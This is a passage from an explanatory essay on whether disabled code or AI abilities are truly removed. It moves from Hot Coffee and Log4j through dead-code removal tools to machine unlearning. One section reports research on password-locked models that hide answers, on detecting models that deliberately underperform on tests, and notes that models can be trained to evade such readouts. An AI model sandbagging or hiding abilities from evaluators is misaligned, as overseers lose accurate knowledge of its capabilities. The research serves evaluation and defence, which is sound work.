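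Whether this code was reachable depends on what the user can change. No sequence of button presses would start the scenes, so for an ordinary player they were unreachable. For someone able to edit the program they were merely dormant, and one flag stood in the way. (People who download an open-weight model have comparable control over its weights.)

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which sets age ratings for games in the United States, had rated *San Andreas* M, for ages 17 and over. At the time, it required publishers to disclose content players could unlock with cheat codes, but its published rules did not mention content players could reach only by modifying the program. Its president, Patricia Vance, at first defended the publisher on that basis. She said that Wildenborg "had to change underlying code", and that developers often deactivated material late in a project without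 removing it.

On 20 July, ESRB (2005) announced that it had revoked the game's rating, and the publisher agreed to tell shops to stop selling the game. The original version received an adults-only rating, and most retailers declined to stock it. The board also began requiring all publishers to disclose relevant content on the disc or remove it, even if they never meant players to see it.

Take-Two (2005) blamed an "unauthorized third party modification". A modification did unlock the scenes, but Rockstar had made them and they came on every disc. Returns of the game cost Take-Two $24.5 million, according to the FTC. The FTC acknowledged in its complaint that the ESRB's published rules had not required disclosure of the hidden content. It still called the advertising deceptive, because the companies had promoted the M rating without mentioning unrated material that could change it.

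The companies settled in 2006 without a fine, as GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* reported, but faced penalties of up to $11,000 for each future violation. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) explains that they also had to maintain a system for reviewing all the content in a game before submitting it for a rating. They were now responsible for knowing about disabled content too.

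Take-Two released a patch for PC owners that stopped the modification from working. The patch added another restriction but left the content on the disc, and it depended on people choosing to install it. Parents might do so, but a player who wanted the scenes had no reason to. In September 2005 the companies released a second edition without the content, and it received the original M rating.

Sixteen years later, Rockstar withdrew a remastered set of three *Grand Theft Auto* games from sale on the PC to remove "unintentionally included" files. People who examined the files reported finding unlicensed music and programmers' comments. PC Gamer's *Grand Theft Auto Trilogy back on PC* also mentioned a suggestion that the Hot Coffee files were among them, but the magazine could not confirm it.

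### Four releases of Log4j

In December 2021, the maintainers of Log4j restricted a dangerous feature, found the restriction inadequate, and then removed the feature piece by piece.

Log4j is a free logging library for Java programs. It supported "lookups", expressions in the form `${...}` that it replaced with a value, such as the current user's name. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java service that finds data and objects by name and could fetch them from other machines through protocols such as LDAP.

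Log4j also carried out lookups it found in the messages it logged. Programs often log text that strangers supply, such as usernames and search terms. A stranger could type a lookup into a form and make the server download and run code from a machine the stranger chose. Apache Log4j's *Security*, the project's own vulnerability list, gives this vulnerability the maximum severity score of 10. The feature was on by default, so a company could be running it even if none of its programmers had ever used it.

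**Log4j 2.15.0**, which SecurityWeek dates to 6 December, turned off lookups in messages by default (The Register, 2021). It also limited JNDI's use of LDAP to the local machine by default, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*.

Attackers could also reach a lookup through parts of a log line other than the message. Programmers could configure Log4j to add a stored value, such as the user's login name, to every line of the log, and Log4j carried out any lookup that value contained. In programs configured this way, an attacker who controlled the login name could still reach JNDI. The foundation at first described this flaw as a way to crash a program. The project's list now gives it a severity score of 9, because in some environments it also allowed an attacker to run code remotely.

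**Log4j 2.16.0** deleted message lookups and turned JNDI off by default. In its announcement, Apache Log4j recommended the deletion but wrote that it was "NOT required" to fix the original vulnerability. JNDI remained in the library, and a programmer could turn it back on with a single setting.

In version 2.17.0, the maintainers removed support for LDAP from JNDI connections and left only the "java" protocol. According to an older Apache Log4j security page, they also replaced the single JNDI setting with three, one for each of its uses. A programmer who needed JNDI for one purpose no longer had to enable it for the others. The same release fixed a separate flaw, in which a lookup that referred to itself could repeat until the program crashed.

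Until version 2.17.1, the component that writes logs to a database could still use JNDI with protocols other than "java". The risk was smaller, because an attacker first needed permission to change the logging configuration.

The first fix was still worthwhile because it closed the route that worked in ordinary configurations, and the maintainers could publish it quickly. But it left the dangerous function in place, so its success depended on the maintainers knowing every other way to reach that function. Removing LDAP support did not require them to know how a malicious lookup would arrive. The project's list now recommends 2.17.0, or a matching release for older versions of Java, even for the original vulnerability. JNDI remained in a reduced form after all four releases.

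### Triggers and the value of deletion

The table sorts the five cases by what triggered the code. It also considers whether deleting the code beforehand would have prevented the harm.

| Case | Trigger | Would deletion have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Inngest | Accident: services lost contact with the flag supplier | It would have prevented the network overload, but not the scheduling errors |
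| Cloudflare | Accident: engineers used a kill switch on a new type of rule | Probably, if they had deleted the test rules instead of disabling them, but they may have wanted the rules again |
| Google Cloud | Input: a faulty policy from Google's own systems | Yes, but Google would have lost a feature that it had just built |
| Log4j | Input: text from strangers | Yes, though programs that relied on the feature would have lost it |
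| Hot Coffee | A person able to modify the program | Yes, on every disc made after the deletion |

Knight's loss was an accident, and nobody chose the blank fields in Google's policy, but attackers could choose the input that reached Log4j. A faulty record reaches a weak point only by chance, so a safeguard that covers nine of ten possible routes removes much of the risk, whereas an attacker will search for the tenth. The gap in Log4j 2.15.0 affected only programs with an unusual configuration, and might never have mattered if accidents had been the only danger.

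Someone who can modify a program can also change its safeguards, so they don't need to find a gap in them. Wildenborg's modification cleared the flag that blocked the scenes. Take-Two promised a new version with "enhanced security", which might have made the next modification harder to write. The ESRB's choice between disclosure and removal was more realistic, since neither depends on players leaving the program unmodified.

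Deleting the code was a simple remedy only for the Hot Coffee scenes, which Rockstar said it had never intended players to reach. Inngest, Google and some Log4j users had reasons to keep the code in question. These five cases illustrate different mechanisms, so they are not evidence of how often deletion would help.

Deleting code also protects only the copies it is deleted from. The clean edition of *San Andreas* did not change the discs people already owned, and a program built with an old version of Log4j kept its message lookups until somebody updated it.

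## Removing code and checking that it has gone

To remove an old function, engineers have to find all of its code, delete it without breaking anything else, and replace every running copy of the program. Feature flags make the search easier, because a flag's name usually marks the places where the program chooses between old code and new. Even so, many unneeded flags stay in programs for years.

### Why flags outlive their purpose

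*Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes the life of a flag at the ride-hailing company Uber. A developer creates an entry for the flag in a central system and adds a matching check to the app's code. The team turns the new feature on for a small group of users and widens the group as long as nothing goes wrong. Eventually the team either gives everybody the feature or abandons it and returns everybody to the old version. Either way, the flag now has a single value, and it is "stale" unless the team wants to keep it as a kill switch. Someone should then delete the stale flag's definition, the checks that read it, the branch that no longer runs and the tests of that branch.

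Nothing breaks if nobody removes a stale feature flag. Uber's engineers, quoted by InfoQ (2020), blamed leftover flags on unclear records of which flags were stale, changes in who owned them, and a lack of incentives to clean up. Stale flags can be hard to identify because a finished flag and a kill switch can look identical in the flag system, where both may have been on for everyone for months.

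Some projects plan the removal from the start. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, developers can note beside a flag the version in which they intend to delete it. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags of Kubernetes and of GitLab, a platform for software developers, through their version histories up to August 2025. The median lifespan was 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. Kubernetes releases new versions less often, and Tërnava calculates that both medians equal about six release cycles. Developers added flags faster than they removed them in both projects, which left 155 active flags in Kubernetes and 403 in GitLab. Eight of the active flags in Kubernetes and 25 of those in GitLab were older than any flag the project had removed.

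An average lifespan calculated only from removed flags can be misleading because it leaves out the flags that nobody has removed, which include some of the oldest. The removed Kubernetes flags had lasted 472 days on average, far less than the median for all flags. Reordering the list of flags can also inflate the counts of additions and removals. When the Kubernetes developers sorted their flags alphabetically in April 2022, the study counted 112 additions and 123 removals on one day. Subtracting this and two similar reshuffles would lower the share of Kubernetes flags eventually removed from 74 percent to about 60 percent.

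Hoyos and colleagues found faster removal in 12 Python projects. According to a summary in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), the projects removed 75 percent of their flags within 49 weeks. The same review reports a survey in which practitioners knew they should remove old flags but used cleanup practices less than any other kind of practice.

Figures for dead code in general are patchier. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) describes a study in which researchers recorded which files a PHP web application used while running. The developers then deleted 2,740 unused files, about 30 percent of one subsystem. In a commercial .NET application, 48 percent of changes to dead methods (functions attached to a type of object) were unnecessary, for example because someone later deleted the method. Each percentage comes from a single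 system, so neither can be treated as a norm.

A method can also leave the list of dead methods because somebody has started calling it again. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examined 22 studies of how long pieces of code last and found only one that distinguished removal from revival. Most published lifespans are therefore of little use for estimating how often dormant code comes back into use.

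### Finding unused code at Google and Meta

Google stores several billion lines of code in one shared repository and has a system for deleting code, called Sensenmann. Norman, a Google engineer, explained the system on the company's testing blog.

Google's build system records what each program and library depends on. If no program includes a library, Sensenmann proposes deleting it. This check doesn't work for programs, because often nothing else depends on them even when they are in use. Each internal program therefore writes a log entry when it runs. Sensenmann marks the programs that have run recently as alive, marks everything they depend on, directly or through other libraries, and treats the rest as candidates for deletion.

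Suppose program A ran this morning and program B last ran more than a year ago. Each has its own library, and they share a third. Sensenmann keeps A, A's library and the shared library, and proposes deleting B and B's library in a single change.

Automated tests make it harder to identify unused code. Google's test system keeps running a library's tests even when nobody uses the library. If test runs counted as use, Google could delete only untested code. Sensenmann, Google's system for deleting unused code, therefore links each library to its test so that it keeps or deletes them together. It infers which test belongs to which library, mainly from their names, and this fails when one test covers two libraries, such as a compressor and the matching decompressor.

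Engineers can put code on a blocklist if it is only there as an example, or if it runs where Google cannot collect logs. Every proposed deletion goes to a human reviewer, and Norman writes that feedback is more often negative than positive. As of 2023, Sensenmann was submitting over 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5 percent of all C++ code at Google.

Sensenmann deletes whole programs and libraries, so it would probably have missed Power Peg, which was part of an order router that Knight used every trading day.

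The equivalent at Meta, the company behind Facebook, is called SCARF, and it works on much smaller pieces, down to a single unused variable. It first builds a graph of which pieces of code refer to which others, using information from the compilers for each language. It then adds records of use from the running systems. A Meta engineering post gives the example of a table that connects web addresses to code:

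```
pages = {
  "/home/":   HomeController,
  "/photos/": PhotosController,
}
```

`PhotosController` appears in the table, so an analysis of the source alone would have to treat it as used. If the logs contain no requests for `/photos/`, SCARF can delete the entry and then the code behind it.

SCARF next looks for parts of the graph that no live code leads to. These can be large groups of functions that call only one another. An earlier version examined each piece separately and missed such groups because every member had a caller. After Meta switched to analysing the whole graph, SCARF removed nearly 50 percent more dead code from one of the company's largest codebases. As a last precaution, SCARF searches all of Meta's code for the name of anything it is about to delete. It then writes a change request for an engineer to review or, in some languages, merges the deletion without review.

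The order of deletion matters when engineers remove a whole product. If they delete stored data before the code that writes it, the code may create more. Meta's SCARF therefore starts with the app on the user's phone, then moves to the server code and then to the data. An address that still gets one request a day blocks automatic deletion until an engineer overrides the block.

Meta reports deleting more than 100 million lines of code over five years, in over 370,000 change requests, but the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". The five-year figure is more plausible, since two of Meta's posts repeat it. Some wrong deletions have reached the live service, usually because the code was used in a way that the graph did not represent.

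### Rewriting the code around a flag

Google's and Meta's systems search for unused code, while Uber's Piranha starts from a flag that people already believe is stale. Piranha takes the flag's name, the value to make permanent, and the name of the developer who should review the result. Every week, Uber's flag system lists the flags that nobody has changed for a period such as eight weeks.

Piranha parses the source code into a tree that represents its structure, which lets it change a whole condition or branch without confusing it with similar text elsewhere. The following example extends the pricing flag from earlier, so that staff get the new prices whatever the flag says:

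```
if flag("new_pricing") or customer.is_staff:
    total = new_price(basket)
else:
    total = old_price(basket)
charge(customer, total)
```

If the permanent value is true, the simplification goes as follows:

1. Replace the flag check with its value. The condition becomes `True or customer.is_staff`.
2. Simplify the condition to `True`. The second half can go because the program never evaluates it once the first half is true.
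3. Replace the whole `if` statement with its first branch, and delete the other.
4. Delete `old_price` if nothing else calls it, along with its tests and the flag's definition.

Two lines remain:

```
total = new_price(basket)
charge(customer, total)
```

If the value had been false, the condition would have become `customer.is_staff`, and both branches would have stayed. Each step is mechanical, but the result is correct only if the value is correct.

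The fourth step is the hardest to automate. Piranha's designers judged it impractical to fully analyse which code becomes unreachable, so they wrote rules for the patterns they saw in Uber's code. Piranha skips flags that hold a number, for instance, because they were rarer and would have taken much more work. By March 2020, Uber had used Piranha to remove around 2,000 flags.

A successor, PolyglotPiranha, lets engineers write chains of such rules that work across several languages. Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024) report in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* that the tool deleted 210,000 lines of dead code at Uber. They add that the soundness of a change depends on how accurate and complete the rules are. A wrong rule can change what the program does, while a missing one may only leave some old code behind.

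### Cleanup by AI coding agents

Since 2025, several companies have used language models for the parts of this work that are hard to capture in rules. Google already had a rule-based flag remover for C++, but it missed some cases. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) describes a replacement built around Google's Gemini model. Ordinary code search finds most uses of the flag. Tests are harder because programmers often give the flag a slightly different name there. The model therefore first reads the tests and marks the variables that stand for the flag. It then deletes the flag and the code that depended on it. Tests that combine several flags remained the most difficult part, as they are for people.

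The food delivery company DoorDash had more than 56,000 feature flags in 2026, and its developers were creating about 2,300 more every month. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) evaluates the company's own cleanup system on 50 stale flags. One AI agent looks up each flag's live value and finds the relevant code. An engineer confirms the value, and then another agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. Engineers accepted 31 of the 50 changes as they were and 14 after minor revision. On average, each change cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes, compared with an estimated one or two hours for a person.

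In all five failures, the agent had deleted most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a chain of calls that ran through several files. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs caused by any of the 50 changes. This is encouraging, although 50 flags from one company are too few to rule out a rare but serious mistake. The system also had the name of the flag and its correct value, which an engineer facing an unfamiliar program would lack.

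*RepoClean* (2026) tested agents without such help. Its 200 tasks come from 34 popular Python projects. For each task, the researchers restored code that the developers had once deleted to a newer version of the project, where it made some tests fail. The agent had to work out which code was obsolete and remove it while keeping the current version intact. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23 percent of the tasks. Agents removed much less obsolete code when the instructions did not ask for cleanup, so a team that uses them to build new features should explicitly ask them to delete the old ones.

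Unused and unreachable code is much easier to spot in short pieces of code. *DCE-LLM* (2025) reports scores above 94 percent for a model specially trained for this task, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in following connections across a whole project.

### What a tool can prove about unreachable code

No tool can determine, for every possible program, whether a given line can ever run. The reason is a result about whether programs finish. Consider this outline:

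```
run(program, data)
old_price(basket)
```

This example assumes that the program on the first line does not itself call `old_price`. The second line runs only if the first finishes, so a tool that could always determine whether the second line is reachable could also determine whether any given program finishes on any given data.

That is the halting problem, and no method solves it in every case. The proof is related to an argument that Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose there were a function `halts(p, d)` that always gave the right answer for program `p` and data `d`. Someone could then write:

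```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will finish, and finishes at once if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. Either prediction is wrong, so no such function can exist.

The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many for a tool to check them all. The result also allows for tools that give correct answers for many programs and no answer for others. For example, a compiler can easily detect that the second `goto fail` in Apple's code made the signature check unreachable.

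When analysis tools cannot determine whether code is reachable, they usually treat it as reachable. They treat both branches of an `if` as possible, even when the data rules one out. This leaves some dead code in place, but a tool that follows the rule strictly and can detect every call will not delete live code.

Some calls are invisible in the source. Languages such as Python and JavaScript let a program choose a function by its name while running:

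```
calculate = find_function("old_" + kind)
```

If `kind` is "price", this line finds `old_price`, although the line doesn't contain that name. SCARF's text search would catch a call that spelled out the full name, but not this one. Logs would show this call only if it ran while logging was on.

It is much easier to check that a known function is absent from a particular build, because the build is a finite file. Engineers can delete the function from the source, rebuild the program from scratch, and inspect the result. Searching for the function's name is unreliable, because compilers sometimes copy a short function's instructions into the places that call it, and many released programs contain no function names. A record of exactly which source code went into the build is better evidence.

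Compilers also delete code, and there is a proof that one of them, CompCert, does so safely. CompCert is a C compiler developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues. It removes calculations whose results nothing uses. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that, if the source program has a well-defined meaning, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source allows. The proof covers the program's exchanges with the outside world and whether it finishes, but not its speed.

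Even with this guarantee, CompCert may miss some useless code. It also preserves mistakes in the source, such as the jump past Apple's signature check.

The guarantee also does not cover engineers who delete `old_price` from the source. They change the program's behaviour on purpose, since setting the flag to false will no longer bring back the old prices. They need to show that the program behaves as before whenever the flag is true, and that nobody will need the false setting again. The first claim could in principle be proved, but the second depends on people's plans.

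### Objections to deleting code

The most serious practical objection to removing code is that somebody may depend on it without anyone knowing. Google's guide to its engineering practices cites Hyrum's Law, which holds that the more users a system has, the more likely it is that some will use it in ways its makers didn't foresee. Google's teams therefore often switch an old system off for short planned periods before they delete it, and make the outages longer as the deletion date approaches. This lets people who depend on the system notice while the team can still switch it back on.

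These trial outages work well for code in regular use, but they can miss code that runs only in rare events. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) lists two risks of removing dead code: the code may be for emergencies, or it may be unfinished work. In the logs, a recovery program that last ran three years ago looks like an abandoned one. Its owners have to say what it is for, which is why a blocklist is useful.

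Deletion can also remove a fallback. The usual reply, which the engineer George Neville-Neil makes in his Kode Vicious column *Removing Kode*, is that nothing is lost because version control keeps every earlier state of the source. This is a good answer for code that someone might want to consult or reuse, but a weaker one for code that a company may need within minutes. Restoring an old function means building and deploying the program again, and the function may no longer fit the code around it. A dormant fallback can stop working in the same way, as Power Peg did after Knight moved its counter, so it is only worth keeping if someone tests it regularly.

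Deleting too little can cause trouble. Lundberg's *The Stale Feature Flag We Deleted That Turned a Feature Back On* describes a flag that had been off for over a year. A colleague deleted the flag but not the feature it controlled. The program then fell back on its default, "true", which turned the feature back on and broke a more important one. The team learned of the problem from a user and took a long time to find the cause, partly because the flag they could have traced it to no longer existed.

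The safe order is to make the flag's value permanent in the code, deploy that version everywhere, and only then delete the stored flag. Engineers should take the value from the flag system, as DoorDash's agents do, because the code's default may differ.

There is some evidence that deleting dead code makes software more reliable. Mockus and colleagues compared changes to the affected files in the three months before and after a cleanup at Meta. According to the shares in their results, the odds that a change would cause an outage fell by more than half after the cleanup. They state a 90 percent decrease, which does not match those shares. The comparison had no control group for outages, and Meta was improving its code in other ways during the same period, so dead code removal may explain only part of the decrease.

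### Four conditions for verified removal

For conventional software, "verified removal" can be defined fairly exactly. A team has verified the removal of a function if it has good evidence for each of four conditions.

**The code is absent from the build.** Inspecting the source and the build made from it can establish this almost with certainty. Code behind a flag set to false does not meet this condition. Neither does deactivated code under DO-178C, although that code may be safe enough for other reasons.

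**Every running copy is that build.** Engineers can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the build and compare it with the fingerprint of the program on each machine. This check would have revealed the server that Knight's technician missed. It needs a complete list of machines, including any switched off for repair. Older builds kept for rollbacks need attention too. A company can often only estimate how many customers have updated the programs on their own devices.

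**No equivalent copy survives.** Someone may have copied `old_price` into another program years ago and renamed it. Text searches find exact copies, and other tools find close ones, but no tool can always tell whether two differently written functions do the same thing. The halting problem also rules that out. AI agents may be making this condition harder to meet. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents duplicate existing functions in different code more often than human developers do. Reviewers were still less critical of the agents' code.

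Tests, a gradual release and monitoring all provide evidence that the rest of the software still works after engineers remove code, but only in situations that occur while they are watching. If a company's year-end accounts still depend on the old function, the failure may not appear until December.

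## What disabling and deleting can mean for a neural network

A neural network has no function like `old_price` to search for, so researchers have proposed several other definitions of deletion. A model can lose an ability under one definition and keep it under another.

### Features that share the same space

A neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called internal states, between its input and its output. Researchers often describe these states in terms of features, such as "this text is in French". Each feature tends to push the state in a particular direction, and a stronger feature pushes it further. A state of four numbers can have at most four directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than four features in it, some must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it causes little trouble as long as the overlapping features rarely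 appear together.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies superposition in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is a list of 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent nine times out of ten, which makes its number zero, and otherwise its number is between 0.2 and 1. The encoder compresses the 16 numbers into a hidden state of four, and the decoder estimates the original 16 from those four.

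In the main experiments, the researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. B moves the hidden state in the positive direction and A moves it in the negative direction, so the state records only the difference between their values. An input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 moves the state by −0.3, and so does an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. If the other features are the same, no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

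Trying to delete B by removing its direction from the hidden state removes the whole line, including A's signal. Across 30 such networks, detection of B fell to chance, but the average squared error on A also rose from 0.020 to 0.046.

If the cosine of the angle between A's and B's directions is *ρ*, removing B's direction shortens A's signal to √(1 − *ρ*²) of its length, or 80 percent when *ρ* is 0.6. A more careful edit can remove B and leave A intact, but it must stretch some states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), which is 1.25 when *ρ* is 0.6 and about 7 when *ρ* is 0.99. In the extreme case, where the directions coincide or are opposite, no such edit exists.

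Training sometimes produces this arrangement by itself. When the researchers trained the encoder without fixing any directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 percent of runs. The share rose to 48 percent when they made the two features appear together as rarely as their set-up allowed, although this also changed how often each feature appeared.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in large language models, which are much harder to trace.

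### Hiding one feature in the autoencoder

Samanta and colleagues also tried silencing B without cutting out its direction. They held the encoder fixed and trained the decoder with a penalty for any output on B. The decoder computes each output as follows:

output = max(0, score + bias)

The score depends on the hidden state. The bias is a single weight that shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount.

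The researchers measured how well the output still detected B using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without B, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. After the penalty training, B's output was almost always exactly zero, so nearly every comparison was a tie. The average AUROC across 100 networks was 0.505.

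The researchers then restored B's bias to a value they had saved earlier, changing nothing else, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. Changing a bias can reveal an ordering of inputs that the cut-off at zero has hidden, though it cannot correct a wrong ordering. For example, suppose an input with B has a score of 0.4 and an input without B has a score of 0.2. With a bias of −0.5, both outputs are zero. With a bias of −0.1, they are 0.3 and 0.1, so the difference is visible again.

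The recovery was partial. With a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1 percent of inputs without B, the restored networks detected 35.5 percent of inputs with B. A further check showed that a larger output was not enough to count as recovery. Replacing the cut-off with the absolute value of score plus bias raised B's output, but the AUROC fell to 0.159, far below chance, because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B.

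The encoder, which produces the hidden state, was fixed, so B's signal was certain to survive there. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the encoder training at the same rate as the decoder. The length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of only 0.501.

B's direction shrank about as much when the researchers started from the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, so the penalty on B was not necessary for the shrinkage. B carried no information about the other features, so its effect on the hidden state added noise to their reconstruction, and training reduced that noise by shrinking B's direction. When the researchers set B to zero in every input, its direction kept its full length.

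Some trace of B remained. A probe is a separate program that learns to predict something from a network's internal states. After the encoder was trained, a linear probe could barely detect B, with an AUROC of 0.511, but a more flexible one reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden state lowered the flexible probe's AUROC to 0.502. A good probe would probably also find some trace of B in an encoder with random weights, so a trace alone does not show that earlier training left it there.

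Samanta and colleagues warn that their study does not show whether unlearning in large language models follows the same dynamics. Their network is tiny, and the feature they suppressed was a known input. The result also depended on the network's design. With one more layer in the decoder, restoring the bias brought the AUROC to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. The repair also needs a bias saved from an earlier copy of the network, which an outsider would not normally have.

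### Definitions of deletion, from weakest to strongest

Unlearning means training or editing a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen data. Under the weakest definition of success, the model no longer gives the unwanted output. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change the weights generally rest on the assumption that answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer-security dangers. Developers compare a model's answers before and after the change (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Checking outputs is sometimes sufficient. If the worry is that a model will reproduce a copyrighted text word for word, the output is itself the harm, and Shankar and colleagues accept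 output suppression as a defence under standard conditions.

A stricter definition also requires that no prompt bring the output back. This definition suits a hosted chatbot, whose users can send it text but cannot change its weights. Testers cannot easily verify that a model meets it, because they can only report that the prompts they tried did not bring the output back.

Researchers can also require that the model's internal states no longer reveal the information. Shankar and colleagues call this "representation-level attenuation" and rank it above suppressing the model's behaviour. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes that a model can pass an output test while its internal states remain nearly unchanged. Unlearning can also destroy those states altogether. A probe would find very little in a model that badly damaged, but the model might not be useful for other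 tasks.

For people who publish a model's weights, it matters more that a little fine-tuning does not restore the ability. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes restoring knowledge from teaching it again. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then tests it on others that cannot be guessed from the first set. With the unlearning methods of the time, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data.

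The strongest definition requires the model to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. Formal definitions in privacy research therefore compare the range of models that unlearning could produce with the range that retraining without the data could produce, as *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains. In practice, researchers often compare only behaviour. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) expect an unlearned model to give similar outputs to a retrained one but not to have the same weights, because very different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour.

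Retraining from scratch without the data meets this definition automatically, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Researchers can avoid that expense by using data that the original model could not have seen. In the TOFU benchmark, they fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors and try to make it forget some of those authors. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), they then compare the result with models that never trained on the chosen authors. Shankar and colleagues reserve the term "true forgetting" for this level and consider it the minimum defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge, but none of the methods they reviewed reached it.

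### Erasure or suppression?

Researchers who use different definitions can describe the same kind of result in opposite terms. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts standard unlearning as erasure, while other researchers say it only suppresses knowledge.

Dingeto wanted to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that lacks it, since both give a wrong answer. The method comes from forensic psychology, where an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto recorded a language model's internal state at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. Using questions the model could answer, Dingeto calculated the average difference between the states for right and wrong options, which gave a direction. On a new question, Dingeto took the option whose state was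 furthest along that direction as the one the model recognised as correct.

One test used a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password. The method found the hidden answers with an accuracy of 0.93, compared with about 0.30 on questions the model could not answer. When Dingeto used unlearning on a model of the same type, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. This difference between hidden and unlearned answers could help an evaluator who suspects that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

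Dingeto considers an ability erased, rather than concealed, if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. This criterion does not depend on the internal readings, so they can serve as a separate check on it. Dingeto also accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the lost knowledge, and therefore agrees with Deeb and Roger on most of the facts. Deeb and Roger looked for information left in the weights, while Dingeto was interested in what a model can use when it is deployed.

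Still, calling a change "erasure" when fine-tuning can undo it may mislead readers into thinking that the information has left the weights. The internal readings do not show that it has. In its main test, Dingeto's study used an unlearning method that misdirects the model's internal states on the chosen topic. A readout that depends on those states could fail even if the weights still held most of what the model needed to answer. Dingeto notes that the readout works only on intact states and that a model can be trained to evade it.

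### The relearning ratio

In this account, suppression stops an ability from showing but leaves it cheaper to restore than to teach from nothing. Removal leaves it no cheaper to restore than to teach to a comparable model that never had it. The relearning ratio, *r*, puts a number on the difference:

*r* = training needed to restore the ability ÷ training needed to teach it to a comparable model that never had it

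Developers often measure training in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. If restoring an ability takes 1 million tokens and teaching it to a comparable untaught model takes 100 million, *r* is 0.01. Anyone with the weights could restore the ability with a hundredth of the training needed to teach it, so the developer has only suppressed it. When *r* is near 1, the earlier learning gives almost no head start, which is what removal should achieve.

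An *r* above 1 means that the ability is harder to restore than to teach. This may help obstruct misuse, but it does not mean that more of the information is gone. The unlearning may have damaged the model in ways that slow all learning, or made this particular topic unusually hard to train on. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, calls this over-unlearning and warns of a "Streisand effect", in which the attempt to hide private data makes it more accessible. For example, an attacker might notice that a model behaves oddly on exactly one person's records.

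The ratio has a published forerunner, the Anamnesis Index, which Chundawat and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. It divides the relearning time of an unlearned model by that of a model retrained without the data. Relearning counts as complete when accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original. The margin is necessary because an unlearned model may quickly regain most of its accuracy and then take a long time to recover the rest. With invented figures, the choice of target can change the result a great deal:

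| Target accuracy | Unlearned model | Model never taught | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 0.02 |
| 90% | 50 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.5 |

A useful report of *r* therefore has to state the target. For dangerous knowledge, the lower target may matter more, since a model that is right 80 percent of the time could already do harm.

The ratio also depends on the training method. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure relearning by adding up a model's remaining error at every step until it has relearned the data, and they acknowledge that the total depends on the learning algorithm. For gradient descent, the kind of weight adjustment described earlier, they derive a limit under simplifying assumptions:

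delay ≤ condition number × excess error at the start

The condition number is the ratio of the error's curvature in the direction where it curves most to its curvature in the direction where it curves least. When this ratio is high, the error resembles a long, narrow valley, and steps small enough to be safe across the valley make slow progress along it. Two models with the same starting error could therefore relearn at very different speeds just because of the valley's shape.

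Tran and Woo try to maximize the delay and treat a longer delay as a sign that the data's influence has gone. A very short delay is good evidence that something remains, but a long one may only mean that the model is in a valley of the loss surface where training is slow. An attacker could switch to a training algorithm that handles the valley better. A claim of removal is therefore more convincing if *r* stays near 1 or above when people have tried several ways of restoring the ability and calculated *r* from the one that took the least effort.

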